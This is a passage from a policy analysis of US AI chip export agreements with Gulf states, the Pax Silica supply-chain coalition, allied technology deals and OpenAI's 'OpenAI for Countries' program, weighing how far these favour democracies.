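In the week of Trump's Gulf visit, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers, part of which is for Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get one fifth, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest.

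In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Two months earlier, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

The licenses came later and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. The preliminary agreement would have given G42 a fifth of 500,000 chips a year, or 100,000, so this was about four months' worth. Microsoft, an American company, had received licenses for its own data centers in the UAE two months earlier.

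Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received a license of the same size on the same day. Commerce made both licenses conditional on security and reporting requirements. That week Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, where the two governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership and he raised a $600 billion investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion. Humain planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, so its first license covered about 6% of that total. The two governments did not publish a split of chips between Humain and American operators like the one reported for the UAE.

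On July 10, 2026, the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE for Nvidia's AI chips, military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the chips as a reward for military help. A few weeks earlier, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had praised the UAE's "courage", according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

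The mix of goods supports the war explanation, because G42's eight-month record of keeping its chips secure does not obviously explain why officials eased the rules on spacecraft at the same time. That record may still have been necessary. In *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, Varghese expected the new status to speed up energy and infrastructure projects as well as AI.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

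Qatar signed its agreement on November 23, 2026, and its published terms are the most precise of the three. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run in Qatar. QAI's share is one third, compared with the one fifth reported for G42 in 2025.

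The security terms cover physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which require an operator to find out who is renting its machines. BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce said these terms are similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals. The published terms do not limit how the Qatari government may use QAI's chips on its own population.

Commerce did not name a chip model or say how much electricity the data centers would need. If the data centers use Blackwell-generation chips, each chip would draw about 1.4 kilowatts by itself and about 1.9 with its share of the processors, networking and fans. Cooling and other losses might add 30% in Qatar's climate, bringing the total to roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip, or 0.74 gigawatts for all 300,000.

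| Chip assumed | Power per chip, with its server | 300,000 chips, with 30% for cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.3 kW | 0.5 GW |
| Blackwell (GB300) | 1.9 kW | 0.74 GW |
| Rubin, the generation after Blackwell | About 3 kW | 1.2 GW |

The chips are unlikely to be H200s, because Commerce described them as worth "tens of billions of dollars." Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 per chip, well over twice what an H200 costs, although the total probably includes servers and networking. In the middle case, QAI would need about 0.25 gigawatts and the American operators about 0.5. Running all year, the data centers would use around 6.5 terawatt-hours, or an eighth of the electricity Qatar now consumes. Qatar has some of the world's largest gas reserves and can probably supply this, which helps to explain why American cloud companies want to build there.

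QAI's share alone equals the most chips that Qatar could have received under the Diffusion Rule with a government agreement, not counting those installed by approved cloud companies. The rule's limit was also in H100s, and Blackwell chips are several times as powerful. The Biden administration had designed a similar exchange, offering more chips for a government agreement, and the Trump administration made the exchange with many more chips.

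Qatar's investment pledge is harder to connect to the chips. Commerce presented the deal as a follow-up to the partnership that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. Commerce put the partnership's total value at $1.2 trillion or more, which is more than five times what Qatar's economy produces in a year. Qatar made the pledge 18 months before it got the chips, and Commerce did not say that QAI would lose its allotment if the investments fell short. The pledge probably helped Qatar become a favored partner, but it doesn't look like a condition that Commerce could enforce.

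A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) described this as Nvidia's first major deal since it reappointed Jensen Huang as chief executive. Israel is to get fewer chips than Qatar over a longer period, although it has about three times as many people. The difference reflects demand and energy as much as policy, because Israel's figure is a forecast of what companies will buy, while Qatar's is the most the US government will permit.

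### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), which the State Department launched on December 12, 2025. Helberg runs the initiative, which brings governments together on the supply chains AI depends on, from critical minerals and energy to chip factories and data centers.

| Date | Who joined |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
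| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | Ten more countries, including Kazakhstan, for a total of 24; the European Commission also signed for the EU |
| August 2026 | Total reaches 25 |

The seven founders and the August total come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and the June total comes from The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Twenty-six countries, not counting the EU, had signed by early December. Saudi Arabia was not among them, and Taiwan and Canada were observers.

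The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage" partnerships at each level of the supply chain, from minerals refining to frontier models, and "seek" to build trusted data centers and cables. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity, which are common complaints about China, though the declaration does not name it. They agree that cooperation matters in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technology. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or voting rules, and it does not mention democracy, elections or surveillance.

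In exchange, members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and the promise is not legally tied to export licenses. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Pax Silica as an about-face from the Diffusion Rule and noted that it had no licensing requirements yet.

Membership in Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore from US chip controls. Singapore was a founder, and on November 15, 2026, it signed a second, more detailed Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. The next day, Johnson reported the BIS rule that put Singapore among five countries whose advanced chip imports now need a license. Saudi Arabia had received chips without joining. Different departments seem to handle Pax Silica and chip licensing separately.

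The seven founders signed the San Francisco declaration along with Qatar, the UAE and India. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, adoption of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

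These working groups could give partners a say in common rules, which the AI Action Plan did not offer, so membership in the inner group matters. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, are not members, although the Dutch signed the first declaration. Washington needs both to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. The inner group does include two Gulf monarchies that make neither product. Taiwan's absence is easier to explain than the Netherlands', since most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state.

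India's place is also a change from the Biden administration, which had put it in the middle group for chips. The officials and analysts who favored a strategy of control would have left it out. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica over China's objections and that some Indian experts urged caution about the geopolitical risks. The Carnegie Endowment reported worries in Washington about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, which would be a reason to recruit India whatever its form of government.

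Helberg explained Pax Silica in terms of shared interests. In June 2026 he compared it to the Abraham Accords, the agreements of Trump's first term in which the UAE and other Arab states established relations with Israel. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that he posed with an Israeli and an Emirati official and wrote that Pax Silica was showing that "shared supply chains builds shared economic security". Helberg's version starts with countries that have something to trade, whereas Amodei's entente would start with ideologically aligned democracies and add others that met its standards.

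The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites new business for European companies and a contribution to "tech sovereignty" as reasons for joining. The Commission had just adopted measures to make Europe's chip supply more resilient. The declaration is loose enough that the Commission can sign it and still try to depend less on American technology.

More governments agreed to an obligation on regulation than to any other. Alongside Pax Silica, 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. JD Vance had asked foreign governments for this in Paris the year before, and a government that had no plans for strict rules gives up almost nothing by agreeing to it.

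Washington has offered partners little money so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would contribute too. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

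A second project would give up to $50 million for a system to check and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the department would expand the system to other partner countries if the pilot went well. The department announced the competition on August 12, and applications closed eight days later. Even if this project spends its full $50 million, the two projects together would total $300 million, about 1.5% of the lowest plausible value of Qatar's chips.

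Hosting a project can also cause political trouble for a partner's government. The Philippines, a member of Pax Silica, plans a technology hub of roughly 4,000 acres. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people were protesting against the hub as the ten governments signed in San Francisco. Filipinos had already demonstrated outside the US embassy in Manila in August. An elected government may find such a hub much harder to deliver than a monarchy would.

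### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Close allies signed a different kind of agreement, called a Technology Prosperity Deal. Britain signed the first on September 18, 2025, during Trump's state visit. The non-binding memorandum covers joint work on AI, civil nuclear power and quantum computing. Around the same time, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. Britain appeared to have done well, since most of the investment promised in the Gulf deals goes to the United States.

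Washington suspended the deal after three months, in December 2025, because American officials were frustrated with Britain over other trade matters, including its tax on large technology companies and its food standards. The suspension became public within days of Britain signing the Pax Silica Declaration. The United States was therefore treating one of its closest allies as a founding partner in AI supply chains while withholding technology cooperation to win trade concessions.

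This exchange of benefits for alignment is the fourth element of the coalition-lead logic, but the alignment had little to do with AI or China. A digital tax or a ban on certain American meat doesn't affect whether democracies stay ahead in AI. If Washington uses its technological leverage on such disputes, it has less left for export controls or security, and partners learn that cooperation may stop for unrelated reasons.

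Japan and South Korea signed Technology Prosperity Deals on October 28 and 29, 2025. Like Britain's, these are nonbinding. They cover AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space, and the governments pledge to adopt innovation-friendly AI policies, promote AI exports together, and protect critical technology more strictly. The last two pledges fit the idea of a coalition lead more closely than anything in the Gulf announcements, because allies would help both to share technology with partners and to keep it from rivals.

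Japan had also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion. They made these promises to get lower tariffs, not access to chips, which their companies could already buy. In January 2026, after both countries had signed, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25%, complaining that South Korea's legislature had not yet approved the trade deal.

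Trump made broader trade agreements in Southeast Asia in the same week as the Japanese and Korean deals. Malaysia agreed not to ban or limit exports of rare earths to the United States, and its companies committed to buy about $150 billion of American chips, aircraft and data center equipment over five years. The law firm Mintz warned in *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025) that many of these agreements were nonbinding. They also bound Washington to little, and thirteen months later BIS imposed its new license requirement on chips going to Malaysia, which makes it harder for Malaysian companies to buy the equipment they had promised to.

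### What selects a partner

Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights and civil liberties, rates countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The ratings in the table come from its *Freedom in the World 2025* report.

| Country | Rating | Chips or other access | Obligations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | Reported plan for up to 500,000 chips a year; 35,000 licensed for G42 in 2025; looser controls since July 2026 | Security rules; matching data center investment in the US; $1.4 trillion pledge |
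| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | 35,000 chips licensed for Humain in 2025 | Security and reporting rules; pledge of nearly $1 trillion |
| Qatar | Not Free | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Security rules, customer checks and BIS monitoring; $1.2 trillion partnership |
| Singapore | Partly Free | License required since November 2026 | Both Pax Silica declarations |
| Malaysia | Partly Free | License required since November 2026 | $150 billion of purchases; no limits on rare earth exports to the US |
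| India | Partly Free | No general license requirement | Both Pax Silica declarations |
| Israel | Free | No general license requirement; companies plan to use over 200,000 chips | Both Pax Silica declarations |
| United Kingdom | Free | No general license requirement; technology deal suspended in December 2025 | Both Pax Silica declarations |
| Japan | Free | No general license requirement; technology deal | Both Pax Silica declarations; technology protection; $550 billion pledge for lower tariffs |
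| South Korea | Free | No general license requirement; technology deal | Both Pax Silica declarations; technology protection; $350 billion pledge for lower tariffs |

This administration's own decisions did not favor democracies. It expanded access for three Not Free countries, tightened it for two Partly Free ones and suspended a deal with a Free one. The third column shows that all four Free countries outside the United States have easy access to chips, but this reflects a license list that predates the administration and grew out of concerns about weapons and diversion.

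Pax Silica's membership is more democratic than the world as a whole. Freedom House rates 18 of the 26 countries (69%) as Free, compared with about 44% of countries worldwide. It rates five as Partly Free and three (Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE) as Not Free. The high share of Free countries could reflect a preference for democracies, but a group recruited only for its supply chains would look much the same, because most countries that make chips, chipmaking tools and advanced machinery are democracies.

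Investment pledges only partly explain the pattern. Every country that received a large chip allotment made an enormous pledge, but Malaysia's promised purchases didn't protect it from the new license requirement. Malaysia lacked a chip agreement with security terms that BIS could monitor, and BIS considered it a diversion risk. The Gulf states accepted monitoring and brought money and cheap energy. The UAE later added military help, and its access widened soon afterward. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor counted, but a government seems to need both something Washington wants and a credible promise to keep Chinese users away from the chips.

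People disagree about whether autocracies should be admitted at all. Supporters argue that the Gulf monarchies can finance and power data centers faster than most democracies, that they would otherwise buy from Huawei or fund Chinese developers, and that American operators will control most of the chips. Opponents reply that all the chips are still on the monarchy's soil, where its government could seize them, and that a state that jails its critics can use its own share of the chips to surveil them. They also doubt that a coalition with such members could ask anyone else to give up AI-powered repression. Much depends on scale and on whether the contracts would survive a serious dispute. Amodei's caution about very large data centers in less democratic countries would apply to a 5-gigawatt campus.

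The published terms exchange benefits for alignment, as they should under the coalition-lead logic. Partners offer investment, light regulation, security for the chips and, in the UAE's case, help in a war. None of the published terms requires a government to treat its own citizens better.

No African country has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Washington has not recruited Ghana or Botswana, although Freedom House rates both as Free. If it chose coalition members for their politics, it would have good reason to invite them. Sharing AI's benefits with them would also cost little, since neither country needs anything close to 300,000 chips.

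## OpenAI for Countries: a company program under the same banner

OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, a week before Trump's visit to the Gulf. The program offers foreign governments much of what the AI Action Plan later promised to willing partners. OpenAI also said it wanted to "spread democratic AI", a political purpose that the rules of the American AI Exports Program lack. The partners it found and the terms it published are therefore a second test of the coalition-lead logic, this time with a seller that said it cared about democracy.

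### The offer of May 2025

OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles", and gave three examples: people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. All three concern the use of AI, and none requires a country to elect its rulers, so a monarchy that met them could fit the definition.

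OpenAI would help a partner country build a data center there, so that the country's data stayed within its borders. Citizens would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, schools and public services. OpenAI also promised to keep improving the security of its models and of the buildings that house them, and to set up a fund for local startups with its own money and local capital.

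In return, the partner would invest in Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI started with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that January. OpenAI described this as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership". The partner would thus help pay for OpenAI's expansion, whereas exporters often lend money to their customers.

OpenAI said it would do all this in coordination with the US government. In a paper on security published the same month, it argued that working closely with Washington was the best way to advance democratic AI. According to CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide*, the company would work with American authorities on where it could deploy its technology under export controls. Export licensing gave OpenAI little choice but to coordinate in the Gulf, but Washington had much less control over what it did in Norway or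 Britain.

### From data centers to classrooms

OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions. RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each with a differently structured deal. Many of the agreements, however, do not involve data centers. OpenAI announced its first three Stargate projects abroad within five months of launching the program, but only one of them is going ahead with OpenAI.

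| Data center | Announced | Planned size | Owner and operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | 1 gigawatt of Nvidia GB300 systems, starting with 200 megawatts | G42 builds it and pays for the buildings; OpenAI and Oracle operate it | Under construction; first 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Stargate Norway, Narvik | July 2025 | 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips | The data center company Nscale and the Norwegian firm Aker, with OpenAI as a customer | OpenAI never signed a contract; Microsoft rents the capacity |
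| Stargate UK, north-east England | September 2025 | 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | Nscale, with OpenAI as a customer | Paused by OpenAI since April 2026 |

OpenAI also announced data center plans with local companies in South Korea, Argentina, Australia and India between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of these began as letters of intent or memoranda. Given what happened in Norway and Britain, such preliminary agreements are weak evidence that OpenAI will end up using data centers in these countries.

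The Norwegian case suggests that OpenAI was sometimes the obstacle. It negotiated for computing capacity at Narvik without reaching an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft then agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at the site, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. Norway's stable democracy, cold weather and cheap hydropower were attractive enough for another American company to take the space.

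OpenAI's reasons for pausing Stargate UK are less clear. When it paused the project on April 9, 2026, it said it would go ahead once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified these conditions as expensive industrial electricity and British copyright rules for AI. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) attributed the pause to OpenAI limiting its spending before a stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may also have contributed.

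Some independent evidence supports OpenAI's complaint about energy. In October 2026 Microsoft left a different Nscale project, a £2 billion data center in Essex whose grid connection had slipped to the 2030s, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Power is a problem for British data centers, whoever the tenant is. In its complaint about copyright, by contrast, OpenAI is asking a democracy to change a law that its own legislature controls. JD Vance had made a similar request of the Europeans in Paris.

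OpenAI had begun to change what it was selling before the pause. In December 2025 it hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the program. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) still described the job as working with governments on AI infrastructure. Five weeks later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) was mostly about getting people to use AI that already existed.

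The "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it. OpenAI found that its heavy users, those at the 95th percentile, used the "thinking" features that handle complicated tasks about seven times as much as the typical user. National income did not fully explain the differences between countries, since Vietnam and Pakistan ranked among the top users of tools that let AI carry out tasks on its own. Osborne's remedy was a set of programs for education, health, job skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and startups.

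| Date | Country | Kind of agreement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | United Kingdom | Government services | A memorandum on using AI in public services and business |
| January 2026 | Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, UAE | Education | AI tools, teacher training and research on learning; in Italy the partner is the universities' association |
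| February 2026 | Estonia | Education | A trial of ChatGPT adapted to the local curriculum |
| February 2026 | UAE | Government services | Work with G42 on a ChatGPT for the government |
| November 2026 | UAE | Government services | Checking permit applications against regulations |
| November 2026 | UAE | Investment and energy | AI for the state investor Mubadala and AI agents for the state oil company ADNOC |
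| November 2026 | UAE | Reseller | A five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools |

Cost probably explains much of the change. In the program's first month, Schwartz (2025) asked in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* whether partner countries could afford it. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs about $30 billion, roughly two thirds of what Estonia's economy produces in a year. Estonia can give its students ChatGPT for a tiny fraction of that, without a new power plant or an export license.

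The change also moved the program toward market share. School licenses mainly add users, while data centers add to the compute that American companies control abroad, which matters for a lead in AI capability. The licenses may still bring influence, since students who learn on ChatGPT may prefer it at work, but a school can change its chatbot much more easily than a country can replace a data center.

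### Stargate UAE

In mid-May 2025, Trump helped unveil a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Led by G42, it was to be the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced that they would build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, inside the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* called it the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries and thanked Trump for making it possible.

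The companies announced much more than they had committed to. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that they had settled only the first 200 megawatts and that G42 would pay for the buildings. At about 2.5 kilowatts for each Blackwell-generation chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts can run about 80,000 chips. The 35,000 that Commerce licensed for G42 in November 2025 would use less than half of that capacity, so the first phase also depends on other chips, such as those for American operators.

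OpenAI and Oracle will run the machines, but G42 owns the site, and the Emirati state controls G42's business at many points. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. He also runs the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund and chairs the government council on AI. An American operator can control who logs in and which models run, but the risk of seizure remains.

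Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI said the cluster could serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. It also said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", although people there could already use ChatGPT.

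The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). The first promise fits the coalition-lead logic. The second also serves the lead, since Emirati money pays for compute on American soil. But OpenAI did not say how much the UAE would invest in Stargate, so outsiders cannot check whether the country has kept that promise.

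MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor backed by G42, also bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. A year later, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join another financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). G42 and its affiliates are therefore OpenAI's landlord and reseller in the UAE as well as part-owners of the company, and the UAE government, which backs them, is a major customer. OpenAI would risk all of these relationships if it refused the UAE something important.

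The 2026 war with Iran changed the plan. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and appeared to show its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

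By September, Emirati officials were revising plans for the rest of the campus. The first gigawatt would continue with added protection against air attacks, while the other four would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain caves for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Supporters of a strategy of control had worried about theft and seizure by the host government, and the war added the danger of attack by the host's enemies. Spreading out the chips makes them harder to destroy in one strike but gives American inspectors more buildings to watch.

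As of October 26, the first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid press release on IT Business Net, gave the same schedule on November 17. Meeting that deadline would give G42 a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the planned campus. Power supply may slow the rest, because the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

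OpenAI already serves some customers from chips inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that the permit project Abu Dhabi's government signed in November 2026 uses such chips. They may not be at Stargate UAE, since Microsoft and others also run data centers in the country.

Stargate UAE is large for a foreign project but small compared with OpenAI's plans in the United States. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, ten times the size of the whole Abu Dhabi cluster (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If both projects go ahead, OpenAI will not depend on the Gulf for most of its compute. This weakens the objection that America is moving its AI lead to the Gulf, although 80,000 of the best chips would still be enough to train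 a powerful model.

### What makes the AI democratic

Most of the partner countries are democracies, but the UAE, which has by far the most agreements, is effectively an absolute monarchy. Of the eight education partners, Freedom House rates Estonia, Greece, Italy, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago as Free, and the UAE and Kazakhstan as Not Free. In Jordan, the eighth, the king appoints the prime minister.

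This is consistent if AI counts as democratic because of who supplies it, as OpenAI's own arguments suggest. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, told Axios in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that "the world's going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]". A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) identified autocratic AI with China. The American AI Exports Program sorts companies in much the same way, with strict rules about Chinese sellers and almost none about buyers.

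OpenAI is more selective with its most dangerous tools. It says its cyber defense program gives special access to Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea and European Union bodies. The company also works closely with Britain on cybersecurity. Freedom House rates all nine countries as Free. OpenAI can therefore run a coalition of allied democracies, and does so where misuse could be worst. Under its rules for national security partners, it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership that persistently departs from its principles, and eligibility is "only a threshold" (OpenAI).

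For the rest of OpenAI's business, the May 2025 definition has to be judged by the terms of use. The hardest case is the Emirati version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version adapted to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The public would keep the global version, with limits on content that Emirati law prohibits.

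OpenAI would do this by training its existing model on further examples, which is much cheaper than training a new one. The extra training can teach the model the local dialect and what to avoid. The result is less reliable than an ordinary filter because a model's answers vary and users find ways around its restrictions.

OpenAI published its rules for local versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as that report. The document is the closest OpenAI has come to a reply to critics. OpenAI argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves and that most want one adapted to their laws and culture. Local versions may change language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

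These are strong rules for a chatbot in an autocracy. Someone in Dubai who asked about a banned subject would at least learn that the answer was incomplete, which a Chinese chatbot may not disclose. But OpenAI set the rules on notices and facts for products that it offers directly to consumers, and the Emirati government's version may not be one. If an official used it to draft a textbook chapter on the country's history and the draft followed the monarchy's line, the official might see a notice about missing material, but students would see only the finished chapter.

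OpenAI says it will not let its models enable mass surveillance or persecution in any deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. It also bars using them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. A system that read every citizen's messages to find critics of the ruling family would clearly break these rules.

OpenAI's published rules are hard to enforce. To detect abuse, OpenAI would need to see some of what Emirati agencies ask its models to do. Yet the program promises governments that they can use their data privately and keep it under their control. The more fully OpenAI keeps that promise, the less it will know about what its customer is doing. An outside auditor with access to usage records could ease this conflict, but the rules do not provide for one.

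Local data storage has a similar problem. OpenAI presented it as a way to protect a country's sovereignty, and it does protect Emirati records from foreign governments. A dissident in Abu Dhabi, however, has more reason to fear the Emirati government, which can more easily demand chats stored in its own jurisdiction. OpenAI says it will safeguard people's privacy, but its rules for local versions do not explain how it would respond if an Emirati court ordered it to hand over a user's chats.

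OpenAI has been more specific about its contract with the US military. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It has published no comparable terms for the UAE. The permit project would probably not cross the third line, since it handles routine checks, such as those on food imports, traces each assessment to a written rule, and leaves the final decision to officials.

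One argument for the program is that refusing to work with the UAE would not make the country freer. Emirati officials could tune an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, without following any OpenAI rules. Albergotti expected governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, partly because dissidents can run open models on their own phones. This argument supports selling ChatGPT to the public, which gains a useful tool and some honesty about censorship. It gives less support to helping the state build a chatbot that takes the government's side, because the program was supposed to be an alternative to AI that governments use to consolidate power.

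### OpenAI's decisions and Washington's

Only part of this record is evidence about American policy; the rest is evidence only about OpenAI. The US government negotiated the framework for the Abu Dhabi campus and decided how many chips could go there. Officials knew that G42 would own the site and who controlled G42, so they, as well as OpenAI, chose an autocracy to host a very large cluster.

OpenAI paused its project in Britain and withdrew from the one in Norway, and no American official had to approve either decision. It had strong commercial reasons to build where someone else would pay. In Abu Dhabi a state-backed company funds the buildings, while in Europe OpenAI would have had to sign long, expensive leases as it prepared for a public listing. A government that wanted democracies to host American AI could have offset this difference with cheap loans or guarantees. EXIM can provide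 both, but it started its AI initiative only in May 2026, after both European projects had stalled or fallen through.

The limits on surveillance and censorship also come from OpenAI. The published terms of the Gulf chip agreements do not include them, so the company could weaken them without breaking any known condition of its access to chips. OpenAI asks more of its partners on this point than Washington does, but it is only one company with one large foreign project, too little evidence to judge how typical this is of American exporters.

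### What other American companies offer governments

Most of OpenAI's recent agreements are ordinary overseas sales. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a multi-year software contract like one Microsoft or Oracle might sign with any large oil company. Using a local reseller is also normal, especially for a foreign company selling to a government.

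Microsoft was in the UAE before OpenAI. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported, and it runs its own data centers there. Its cloud business has many customers who can fill a data center, which helps explain why it could use the Norwegian capacity that OpenAI did not take. Nvidia sells the chips and helps countries such as South Korea plan how to use them. It promotes "sovereign AI" as eagerly as OpenAI does, but it faces fewer decisions about what citizens may read because it does not run a national chatbot.

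Anthropic's government partnerships are smaller than OpenAI's. It began a trial of its Claude models with teachers in Iceland in November 2025 and signed an agreement with Rwanda on health and education in February 2026. Anthropic has argued more fully than OpenAI has for a coalition of democracies, but it has also taken Gulf money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its financing round in September 2025, and MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that owns part of OpenAI, joined the next one in February 2026.

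OpenAI's offer differs mainly in how much it combined: a data center, a chatbot for the whole population, a startup fund and a contribution from the partner country to OpenAI's expansion in the United States. Few countries can buy all of that. The UAE came closest because it had the money, land and energy, and its government could commit them without voter approval.

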